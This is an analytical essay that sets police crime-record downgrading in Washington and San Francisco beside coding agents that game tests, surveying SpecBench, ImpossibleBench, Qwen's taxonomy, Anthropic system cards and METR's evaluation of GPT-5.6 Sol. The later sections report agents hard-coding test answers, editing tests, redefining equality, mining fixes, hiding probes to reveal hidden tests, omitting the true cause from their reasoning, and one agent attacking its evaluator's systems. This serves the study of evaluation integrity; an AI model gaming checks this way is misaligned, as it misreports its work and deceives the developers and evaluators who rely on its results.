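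Reviewers need a usable narrative to check a classification, but Mark43 let officers submit reports without one. The inspectors examined 107 reports that supervisors had rejected and found that 66 had blank or inadequate narratives or lacked other required information. The sample shows why supervisors rejected reports, but not how common blank narratives were overall. In 13 cases, the supervisor returned the report without explaining what was wrong.

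Errors could also occur before police wrote a report. In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to log three calls as one event. The dispatcher queried this, and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries close together. The inspectors wrote that the supervisor had thought the calls were related, so this was probably an honest mistake. But if the dispatcher hadn't queried it, the result would have been the same as when British officers deliberately counted several break-ins as one crime.

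MPD accepted all five of the inspectors' recommendations. It restricted permissions to edit reports in April 2026 and expects a new branch that will check classifications to be fully operational by the new year. It refused only to compare emergency calls with the resulting crime reports. It argued that operators don't classify calls under D.C. law, so an officer at the scene will often reach a different conclusion. The inspectors replied that they were not treating every difference as an error, but wanted to find incidents that officers had left out of the crime reports or recorded too few times. Without the calls, the new branch will struggle to find thefts that nobody recorded, although it can still catch those filed under the wrong heading.

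Two of the 13 officials who had been on leave had left the department by the day the inspector general reported, and the other 11 were still on leave, according to the Associated Press.

### Whether crime really fell

Crime may still have fallen even though officials downgraded some offences. The police union points out that the city reported a 28 per cent drop in violent crime in 2024, whereas the FBI's data showed a rise of nearly 2 per cent. The inspector general's staff warn that the two figures are not directly comparable. The FBI counts victims, while MPD counts incidents. An attack with pepper spray may be a simple assault under D.C. law, but the FBI counts it as aggravated. The FBI's figures also include incidents recorded by other agencies, such as the transit police.

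Fixed differences like these explain why one total is higher than the other, but they don't explain as well why one fell by more than a quarter while the other rose slightly. Downgrading could explain part of the gap, especially if staff later corrected the offence codes for the FBI but didn't change the local classification. A change in the mix of crimes could also explain part of it, for example if more incidents in 2024 had several victims.

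MPD counts assault with a dangerous weapon as a violent crime but leaves out simple assault. The Washington Free Beacon (2025) reports that the city recorded 1,026 assaults with a dangerous weapon in 2024, 27 per cent fewer than in 2023. That is a fall of about 380, and to produce all of it by downgrading, officers would have had to downgrade that many more assaults in 2024 than in 2023. This is possible in a department where one captain relabelled 360 thefts, but it would have required a sharp increase in downgrading in a single year.

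Killings are much harder to relabel. Carroll said homicides, shootings and carjackings had fallen steadily since 2023, and Bowser and other city leaders say the federal deployment accelerated a decline already under way. By mid-May 2026, killings were down a further 36 per cent on the year before, but recorded assaults with a dangerous weapon were up 37 per cent. Serious assaults may have become more common, and officers may also have stopped downgrading them once investigators were watching, in which case part of the increase comes from better records.

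### San Francisco's "suspicious act towards female" label

Police in San Francisco may have misclassified sexual assaults without any target to meet. In a 2026 investigation that Hot Air quotes at length, the San Francisco Standard found that officers had used the non-criminal label "suspicious act towards female" more than 3,300 times since 2003. Nobody knows how many of these reports involved an alleged sexual assault, but in roughly 300 cases since 2015 the emergency call had been dispatched as a sexual assault. One woman had a forensic examination and learned almost two years later that the police had filed her case under this label. Reports with no other label don't count as rapes in the totals that the city sends to the FBI. San Francisco police cleared 14 per cent of rape cases in 2025, half the national rate, according to an investigation summarised by Longreads (2026). Leaving unsolved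 cases out of the total inflates even that rate, and Hot Air's writer suggests that this was the motive. However, the label was in use more than twenty years before the Standard drew attention to the clearance rate, and the newspaper's reporting, as quoted, mentions no target, order or threat of demotion. Overwork, poor training or disbelief of victims could explain the misclassification just as well. The unit that investigates these crimes had shrunk from 72 officers in 2019 to 38.

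## Coding agents that write code for the visible tests only

To check whether a theft in Washington was labeled correctly, reviewers had to go back to the officer's written account. A program is easier to check because anyone can run it on new inputs. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a function that returns the number of days in any month of any year. The agent can see three tests, for January 2023 (31 days), April 2023 (30 days) and February 2024 (29 days, a leap year). It writes a function that stores these three answers and returns 31 for any other month.

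The function passes all three visible tests. The developer then runs 12 held-out tests, one for each month of 2025. The function passes for the seven months with 31 days and fails for the other five. It fails for April because it stored the answer only for April 2023. Its pass rate is 100 per cent on the visible tests and 58 per cent on the held-out tests.

The gap depends on which tests the developer holds out. It would be zero if those tests covered only January, March and May 2025, and 100 points if they covered only the five shorter months. An unlucky choice can make an honest mistake look worse than special-casing. For example, another agent might write a function that uses the correct length for each month but treats every fourth year as a leap year. In the real calendar, century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not.

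| Function | Visible tests | Months of 2025 | February in 1900, 2000, 2100 and 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores three answers, otherwise returns 31 | 3 of 3 | 7 of 12 (gap 42 points) | 0 of 4 (gap 100 points) |
| Makes every fourth year a leap year | 3 of 3 | 12 of 12 (no gap) | 1 of 4 (gap 75 points) |
| Follows the full calendar rule | 3 of 3 | 12 of 12 (no gap) | 4 of 4 (no gap) |

A developer who held out only the months of 2025 would miss the leap-year mistake. If the developer held out only the century Februaries instead, the gap would be 75 points, compared with the 42 points that the stored answers produce on 2025.

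### SpecBench: single features and combinations

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used the same subtraction on 30 much larger programs. Their benchmark, which came out in May 2026, defines what they call the reward hacking gap:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The smallest task is to write a parser for JSON, a common data format, and the largest is to write an operating system kernel. The researchers' reference version is about 1,500 lines long for the parser and about 110,000 for the kernel. The agent gets a specification in ordinary language, starter code with the functions left unwritten, and a set of visible tests. Each task has on average 59 visible tests and 93 held-out tests.

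Most held-out tests combine features that most visible tests check one at a time. One task is to build a database that answers queries. The visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test requires all three in a single query. The researchers argue that this adds no new requirement, because the specification already states that people will use the features together. The reference versions pass every test, so it is at least possible to satisfy both sets.

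The study covered two commercial agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source agent OpenCode, which ran several other models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code and decided which version to build on. The study compared three such programs. Linear always continues from the latest version. Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE can branch off from earlier versions and favours those that score best. The experiments took about 2,000 runs and cost nearly $39,000.

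All four authors work at the company Weco AI, and three of them also co-authored AIDE, so they had some interest in how the three programs compared. The results only partly favor AIDE, which gave Codex its best held-out scores but also gave OpenCode its largest gap.

Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the held-out scores were much lower and varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between visible and held-out scores was roughly 43 to 48 points with all three outer programs. A developer who saw only the visible results would have had no reason to prefer one agent to another or to suspect a problem.

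The gap also grew with the size of the program. The abstract reports growth of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, but omits that the figure describes the worst runs rather than typical ones. The main text gives about 27 points and applies it to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. On that estimate, the level would be 27 points higher for a 50,000-line program than for a 5,000-line one. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared = 0.21), but the largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

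Giving the agents more attempts didn't close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the search went on. The same pattern appeared in an earlier version of the study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix. In that version, agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. In 73.8 per cent of cases, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. The difference between the two success rates rose from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 points after 100.

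That result is weaker evidence of gaming than it looks, because an honest improvement to one small part can also have little effect on a full workload. Some agents did cheat, for instance by writing a kernel that worked only for a narrow range of inputs. The researchers asked the model to review its own history for signs of reward hacking. This lowered the rate from 78.5 to about 60 per cent in two of the four versions tested and had no benefit in the others. On a second set of tasks, one version raised the rate from 44 to 65 per cent.

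### The compiler made of stored answers

The clearest special-casing in SpecBench came from the task of writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, ran them and stored their output in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computes a short code that identifies a program's text, looks up that code in the table and produces instructions that print the stored output.

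It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. This is the same problem as with the calendar function, on a larger scale, except that the calendar function had a default answer that was sometimes right.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. Codex also produced the table that exploited the tests, but AIDE chose it over the better program because AIDE compared only visible scores, and the table's was higher. No training took place during the experiment, so a target can favour special-casing through selection alone.

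Zhao and colleagues sorted a sample of programs into genuine solutions, programs whose features failed to work together, programs that failed on unusual inputs, and deliberate exploits. Deliberate exploits were rare, and the two kinds of failure were much more common. One program, a database, had separate code for each type of query. It passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues write that the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests here, but the 65-point gap still counts towards their measure of reward hacking.

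### How much of the gap is inability

Models that scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, tended to have larger gaps. The researchers conclude that less capable models "tend to reward hack more". A simpler explanation is that weaker models are worse at building large programs. They can get one feature working when a test checks it, but they can't make ten work together. MMLU is a crude measure of programming ability, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they split the models by scores on a software benchmark. The weaker group produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs whose features didn't fit together.

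An honest agent would show a gap too. Suppose it debugs each feature until the visible test passes, and each feature then works in nine new situations out of ten. If the failures are independent, a held-out test that combines three features will pass with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The visible score is 100 per cent and the held-out score is 73 per cent, so there is a gap of 27 points without any gaming. With five features per test, the gap would be 41 points. Larger programs have more features that interact, so the gap would grow with program size for an honest agent too.

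The time limits probably made this worse. Each step lasted at most ten minutes, or twenty for compilers, and a full search typically took two to four hours. A human team would not finish an operating system kernel in that time, and nobody would call it gaming if the parts didn't fit together.

The best evidence on this question comes from an experiment in which the researchers showed the agents more tests. If an agent is able to combine features but doesn't bother because nothing checks it, visible tests of combinations should close the gap. If it isn't able to, they should make little difference. Both things happened:

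- On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The agent could evidently do much of the work once it had feedback. There are only 11 held-out tests for this task, however, so the whole improvement amounts to about three tests.
- On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. The researchers think the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that made conflicting demands on the same code.
- On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the combinations were simply hard to get right.

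The database result is still a real problem, because the specification told the agent that people would combine the features, yet the agent made them work together properly only when a visible test required it. This is output distortion by neglect, like Bristol Eye Hospital's treatment of follow-up appointments, although the agent may not have detected that anything was missing.

A compiler that was not written for SpecBench also had a gap between its visible and held-out scores. Claude Opus 4.6 built it under human supervision, using a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs as its target. It passed 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two, instead of reporting an error. The collection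 checks only that valid programs run correctly, so nothing had prompted Claude to make the compiler reject invalid ones.

Zhao and colleagues also call this reward hacking, but it looks more like an oversight, since the test authors made the same omission. The comparison is also weak because half of the 299 held-out tests came from the collection that Claude had used during development. Those tests weren't new to this compiler, so its true gap may be larger than 14.5 points. Another 61, about a fifth of the held-out tests, check for error messages, which the visible tests of single C features don't cover, so they don't measure whether the visible features work together.

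A small gap can also mislead. On the C compiler task, some programs had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all and failed both sets of tests. The researchers acknowledge that a small gap doesn't prove a program correct, since the held-out tests are only a sample too. The SpecBench gap is a good measure of how far a visible score overstates a program's quality, but someone has to look at what the agents did to tell how often they game their tests.

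### Seven ways to game a test suite

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies what agents do rather than how their programs score. The team, which develops the Qwen language models, used an automated reviewer to examine how one of its models went about fixing faults in real software projects during training. The reviewer looked at the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and changed, and the websites it consulted. The team distinguishes seven behaviours:

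| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of attempts | Share of those attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | Writes code for the particular inputs, names or outputs in the visible tests | 30% | 52% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Decides what to change by reasoning about how the grader works | 9% | 56% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Changes the tests or their expected answers | 4% | 47% |
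| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changes the settings that control which tests run and how | 8% | 41% |
| Repository-history mining | Searches the project's saved history for the fix | 21% | 57% |
| External fix lookup | Searches the web for discussion of the fix | 7% | 62% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Downloads or copies the finished fix | 4% | 72% |

Visible-test overfitting is special-casing, and both kinds of tampering weaken the tests. In the last three rows, the agent finds an answer someone else wrote. That answer may be good code, but passing the tests is no longer evidence that the agent can solve the problem.

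These figures are rates of behaviours that the team calls "hacking-susceptible", meaning that they give an agent an opportunity to game, not rates of proven gaming. Some of the team's examples are ambiguous. In one, an agent working on a date library noticed that the visible tests used the default settings and expected calendar arithmetic, so it wrote separate code for those settings. The team lists this as overfitting, but a programmer who read the tests to find out what the project's owners wanted might well have written the same thing. In an example of test-oracle tampering, the agent added a test file to reproduce a fault, despite an instruction to leave the tests alone. It broke the instruction, but writing such a test is normal practice and doesn't help faulty code pass.

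A correct program can fail a flawed test. The team found one task whose test expected a message with a spelling mistake. A program that spelled the message correctly would fail, so an agent that saw the test could pass only by copying the mistake.

About 60 per cent of all attempts passed, but those involving overfitting or tampering passed less often. The team takes this as a sign that its precautions, such as removing later changes from the project's history, had made these shortcuts less effective. However, agents may turn to shortcuts mainly on tasks they are already failing, which would lower their pass rate on those attempts whether or not the shortcuts worked.

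Copying the finished fix was the most successful behaviour, and finding one takes some skill. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, reports that this kind of gaming is far more common with newer, more sophisticated models than with older ones. It compared benchmark scores under standard and stricter arrangements. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.2 per cent of the tests under the standard arrangements and 82.0 per cent under the stricter ones. OpenAI's GPT models generally had smaller gaps and didn't get worse in the same way. Cursor sells a competing product, but it reported that its own model had the largest gap on one of the benchmarks, which makes the study more credible.

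In SpecBench, by contrast, the weaker models had larger gaps. The two findings are compatible if they measure different things. Better models write programs whose parts work together better, which narrows the SpecBench gap, and they are also better at finding answers left where they can access them.

### What developers have reported since 2025

In February 2025, Anthropic described special-casing in its system card (a report on a new model's tests and risks) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model occasionally returned the expected test values instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes it changed the tests to match its code's output.

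The model usually added special cases late in a task, after it had tried several general solutions, run the tests and repeatedly failed to fix the errors. It did so particularly when the tests had conflicting requirements or when unusual inputs wouldn't fit a general approach. This supports the idea that agents take shortcuts on problems they are failing to solve, so inability and gaming can occur in the same task. The special cases then hide the failure, whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

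The model often added a comment to the code that identified the special case and the test it was for, whereas staff who altered ambulance times left no such notes. But developers can't rely on a model to disclose what it has done. In another experiment in the same system card, researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions along with grading code that revealed the answer. When this led the model to change its answer, its written reasoning never mentioned the code as the cause.

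Anthropic attributed the special-casing to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. People who tried the model before its release missed it because it was infrequent in normal use and mostly appeared after several failed attempts, but automated classifiers found it in the training records. Anthropic changed the training and said this significantly reduced the behaviour, but the card gave no rate, so outsiders could not tell by how much. The company advised developers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for unexpected changes to test files, comments that mention particular tests, and long cycles of editing and testing a single file.

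Later system cards include more measurements, but the measurements don't all count the same thing. The Claude 4 system card, as quoted in a forum post by Taucher (2025), separates hard-coding (writing code that outputs the expected values) from special-casing (writing code that isn't general enough). The second definition could cover an honest but incomplete attempt, depending on how reviewers apply its phrase "to pass tests". The figures can also be wrong. Anthropic corrected its results for a set of impossible coding tasks in September 2025, more than three months after first publishing the card, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

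Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Its key findings report that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheats in its training tasks "at or near the lowest rates of any recent model". This rate covers every kind of cheating, not just special-casing, and counts only successful attempts, so it could fall because the model tries less often or because the company has closed loopholes in the tasks. The model used answers that had leaked into its coding environment, without telling the user, about as often as earlier models did, though significantly less often than Claude Opus 5.

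According to the same card, at the start of reinforcement learning the model reasoned about a grader in most long coding tasks, even though its instructions hadn't mentioned one. The rate stayed fairly constant. Anthropic doesn't think that most of these cases led to gaming. But the Qwen Team would presumably count some of this reasoning as evaluator-aware patching, which is another reason not to compare rates from different developers directly.

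More precise figures exist for coding problems that have no honest solution, which the research benchmark ImpossibleBench also uses. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model gamed 37.5 per cent of such problems and Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0 per cent. When the instructions told the models not to game the tests, the rates fell to 20.0 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. These rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary work, because none of the problems has a general solution that passes, the situation in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to start special-casing. The rates are still useful for comparing the two models. Mythos Preview gamed less often than Opus 4.6 without the instruction, and the instruction reduced its rate by more.

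## Coding agents given tests that cannot be passed honestly

Suppose the developer who wanted a calendar function mistakenly writes a test that requires it to return 31 days for April 2023. A correct function returns 30 and fails. An agent can pass only by adding a special case for that month, changing the test, or finding some other trick. If it passes, the developer knows without reading the code that the agent broke the specification.

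*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately introduces this kind of mistake into hundreds of tasks to measure how often agents game tests they can't pass honestly.

### How the researchers made the tasks impossible

ImpossibleBench adapts 103 short algorithm puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 faults in large open-source projects from SWE-bench Verified. A puzzle needs a single function, while fixing a fault can mean changing several files. Each task has two impossible versions. In the one-off version, one test has the wrong expected answer. For example, it might require a function to return 31 as the number of days in April. The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds a copy with a different answer, so the function would have to return both 30 and 31 for April.

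Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, changed the tests. To check the changed tests on the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran them on the project's own fix and on the unfixed code, and discarded any task where either passed. This removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off tasks and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones. The check can't catch a test file that doesn't run, because such a file fails every program. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that reused the benchmark, dropped 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the changed test file was broken. Special-casing can't make a broken test file pass, so the original rates may be a little too low.

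The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed. They had instructions not to modify the tests and to stop if they found a flawed one.

### How often the agents passed, and how

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, compared with 50 per cent of the conflicting tasks for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49 per cent for OpenAI's o3. The models gamed the short puzzles much less under the same strict instructions, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off versions.

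Zhong and colleagues found four main methods:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Changing the test | Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a check, so that it required two things to be the same instead of different |
| Redefining "equal" | GPT-5 wrapped an error code in an object that counts as equal to any text |
| Keeping a count | Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a function return a different database name the second time the test called it |
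| Special-casing | GPT-4.1 looked for the exact name that the test used and returned the answer it expected |

The middle two methods can pass conflicting tests, which a stored answer can't do because it can't be both 30 and 31. One uses an object that equals everything, and the other uses a function that changes its answer on the second call. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, with each method appearing in more than 14 per cent of their passes. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, doing so in more than 79 per cent of their passes.

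More capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, although the newer Claude models passed fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The general trend may reflect greater ability rather than a greater inclination to game, because the benchmark counts only successes and a weak agent may try to get round a test and fail. Agents also gamed the impossible version more often when the original task was easy. The researchers suggest that an agent may need to understand a project before it can take a shortcut.

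The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which counted attempts whether or not they worked, gives some support to this reading. It found that every model it tested tried to cheat in some cybersecurity tasks, with no clear trend as capability increased. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Stricter instructions, locked tests and permission to stop

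The researchers tried four sets of instructions on the conflicting puzzles. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, although no code could do both on these puzzles. GPT-5 and o3 each passed more than 85 per cent of the puzzles under these instructions, and also when told only to write a function that followed the specification. The strictest set told the agent to look for flawed tests, to stop and explain any it found, and not to fit its code to them. Under that set, GPT-5's pass rate fell to 1 per cent and o3's to 33 per cent.

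Instructions had much less effect on the SWE-bench tasks. Strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting version from 66 to 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 per cent.

Hiding the tests reduced gaming almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks, presumably because tests also help with honest work. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of the lost performance. Read-only access worked well at reducing gaming by Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it couldn't prevent agents from special-casing tests or redefining "equal".

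The agents' instructions told them to stop at a flawed test, but they also had a practical reason to continue, because the program that ran them kept reporting failures and asking for another attempt. This feedback raised the average pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 per cent, and honest passes on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent. The researchers then gave agents a phrase to submit if they found an error in the task, which ended the run and asked for a human. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks then fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The option slightly lowered scores on the original tasks.

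Much of GPT-5's and o3's gaming on these tasks depended on the models having no accepted way to report that the job couldn't be done.

### Models released in 2026

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave newer models 20 small Python tasks built on the same principle. In one, a function had to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but one of its five tests required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers instructed the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and told it that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts, some with added pressure or a warning that a human would review its changes.

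| Model | Gamed the tests | Clearly explained the conflict when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 of 103 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 30 of 83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 23 of 78 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 70 of 83 |

The two Claude models told the user about the bad test in 238 of their 240 attempts. Only Qwen and DeepSeek edited the test file, in 27 attempts between them. The others changed their code until the bad test passed. Ozer and Nti added Gemini and Kimi after the planned experiment, so the results for those two models are exploratory.

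The Claude models' clean record may not extend to harder problems. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested the 5.5 versions of the models on impossible LiveCodeBench puzzles. Sonnet passed 21.7 per cent, Opus 2.8 per cent and Haiku, the smallest, 1.7 per cent. Sonnet's behaviour evidently depends on the task or on how the researcher words it.

Ozer and Nti then repeated part of their experiment with extra guidance. They told the agent that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, that it should leave such a test failing and explain why rather than fit the code to it, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models gamed the tests in any of the 280 attempts. The agent received all these instructions together, so it isn't clear which of them mattered most. The tasks were also small enough for the conflict to be obvious.

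### What a pass on an impossible task proves

In SpecBench, an agent that can't combine features well enough shows a gap, just as one that games its tests does. An impossible task makes it much easier to tell the two apart, because inability makes a pass less likely. An agent that misunderstands leap years will fail a test that requires April to have 31 days, as will an agent that gets the calendar right. To pass by honest mistake, an agent would have to make the exact error that the altered test requires and still pass the other tests.

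The design also needs no judge to decide whether a pass was honest, which is hard to do on ordinary tasks. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, gave agents internet access and told them not to cheat. A majority vote of nine language-model judges flagged cheating on 20 to 36 per cent of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code. But the judges disagreed on 40 to 57 per cent of tasks.

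A pass shows that the agent broke the specification, but not why. Programmers often treat the tests as the better guide to what a project's owners want, since a written description may be vague or out of date. An agent that does the same is choosing between two conflicting instructions. The strict instructions in ImpossibleBench mostly remove this ambiguity by telling the agent what to do about flawed tests, so GPT-5's 54 per cent is hard to excuse as a reasonable reading of the request. Gaming is easier to excuse in the main experiment by Ozer and Nti, because the agent learned that its work would be accepted only if every test passed. The gaming stopped when the extra guidance removed that ambiguity.

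Even with strict instructions, it is sometimes unclear whether a model cheated deliberately. In one SWE-bench task, the agent had to stop a database tool from relying on two outdated option names. The altered test expected the old name to take priority when a user supplied both the old and the new. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility, which is a common and legitimate reason to keep old behaviour. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

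An agent that hides a special case can also have the same pass rate as one that reports it. Kimi broke the specification in 83 attempts but usually told the user and asked them to correct the test. Gemini never clearly explained the conflict. A developer who reads Kimi's report can fix the code quickly, but Gemini's special case might stay in the program for years.

### Tests that are impossible by accident

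Developers also write impossible tests by accident, and benchmarks contain many of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 59.4 per cent of these problems had serious flaws in the tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a perfect programmer.

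That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The share among the other 362 is probably lower, since o3 could usually solve them. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

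Agents don't see the tests in the standard version of SWE-bench Verified, so they can't special-case them as they did in ImpossibleBench. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. This is hardly gaming, since a human expert on the project would use the same knowledge. But a pass is then better evidence of what the model has read than of whether it can fix an unfamiliar fault.

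OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public tasks. Human engineers, with five reviewing each flagged task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken tasks the filter didn't flag.

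OpenAI has some interest in blaming failures on the tests, because its models compete on these benchmarks. But it also published evidence against its own model's scores and gave examples of faulty tests that anyone can check.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. That is 587 of the 731 tasks, which is more than honest work would easily explain:

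- The agent-assisted review found 531 tasks that weren't broken. In about 30 of the others, the main fault was that the tests were too lax, so even an incomplete program could pass. That makes 561 tasks on which an honest agent had a fair chance.
- The top model therefore passed at least 26 tasks where the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading.
- With the engineers' figures, the same calculation gives at least 36.

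An agent can pass some of these tests honestly, such as by guessing a function's name from the way the project names others. It can also pass by remembering the published fix or copying it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. A high score on such a benchmark reflects a lot of real programming, since most tasks are sound, but a difference of a few points between two leading models may come from luck, memory or copying.

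Accidentally impossible tasks can also lead agents to do worse things than write bad code. AISI misconfigured one of its cybersecurity tasks, making it impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### A waiting limit and no free beds

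A hospital with no free beds may have no honest way to meet a 12-hour limit on trolley waits, which puts it in a similar position to a coding agent given a test it cannot pass honestly.

In 1938 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "innovation" for when people accept an approved goal but turn to illegitimate means because the legitimate ones are blocked. Ozer and Nti put an agent with an impossible test suite in the same category. The idea applies equally well to the hallway trolleys.

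However, a waiting limit is rarely impossible in the way a conflicting test is. No program can honestly return both 30 and 31, but a hospital with a few weeks' notice can postpone operations, open a ward or arrange earlier discharges. If a minister had excused every hospital that claimed to have no beds, some of those excused could have found beds. Zhong and colleagues knew their tasks were impossible because they had designed them that way, but a minister would have had to investigate each hospital's claim.

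Reporting failure also had worse consequences for hospitals than for agents. An agent that used the option to stop failed only that task, whereas a hospital that reported missed targets risked a lower star rating and the dismissal of its chief executive. The clinical exceptions and the 2 per cent margin in the four-hour target could allow for an unusual patient or a bad night, but not a long shortage of beds.

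The results for GPT-5 and o3 suggest that an easier way to admit failure would reduce gaming. They are only indirect evidence about hospital managers, and even among agents, Claude Opus 4.1's behavior hardly changed. But some agents did slightly worse on solvable tasks when they had the option to stop, and a hospital that could declare itself full without consequences would have less reason to look for beds.

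### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Gaming can also make it hard to measure an agent's ability on tasks that have honest solutions. METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, measures ability by a 50 per cent time horizon. It gives a model software tasks that would take a skilled person different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this isn't how long the model can keep working. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, but it would fail half of such tasks.

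In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

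The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which may be unfair to a model that cheated because it was easier. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding the answer instead of solving the problem. Discarding them left METR with no results for several of the long tasks, which show where a strong model begins to fail, so the upper end of the interval is more than a year.

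The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. By comparison, the altered ambulance times did not distort the figures enough to hide the service's improvement.

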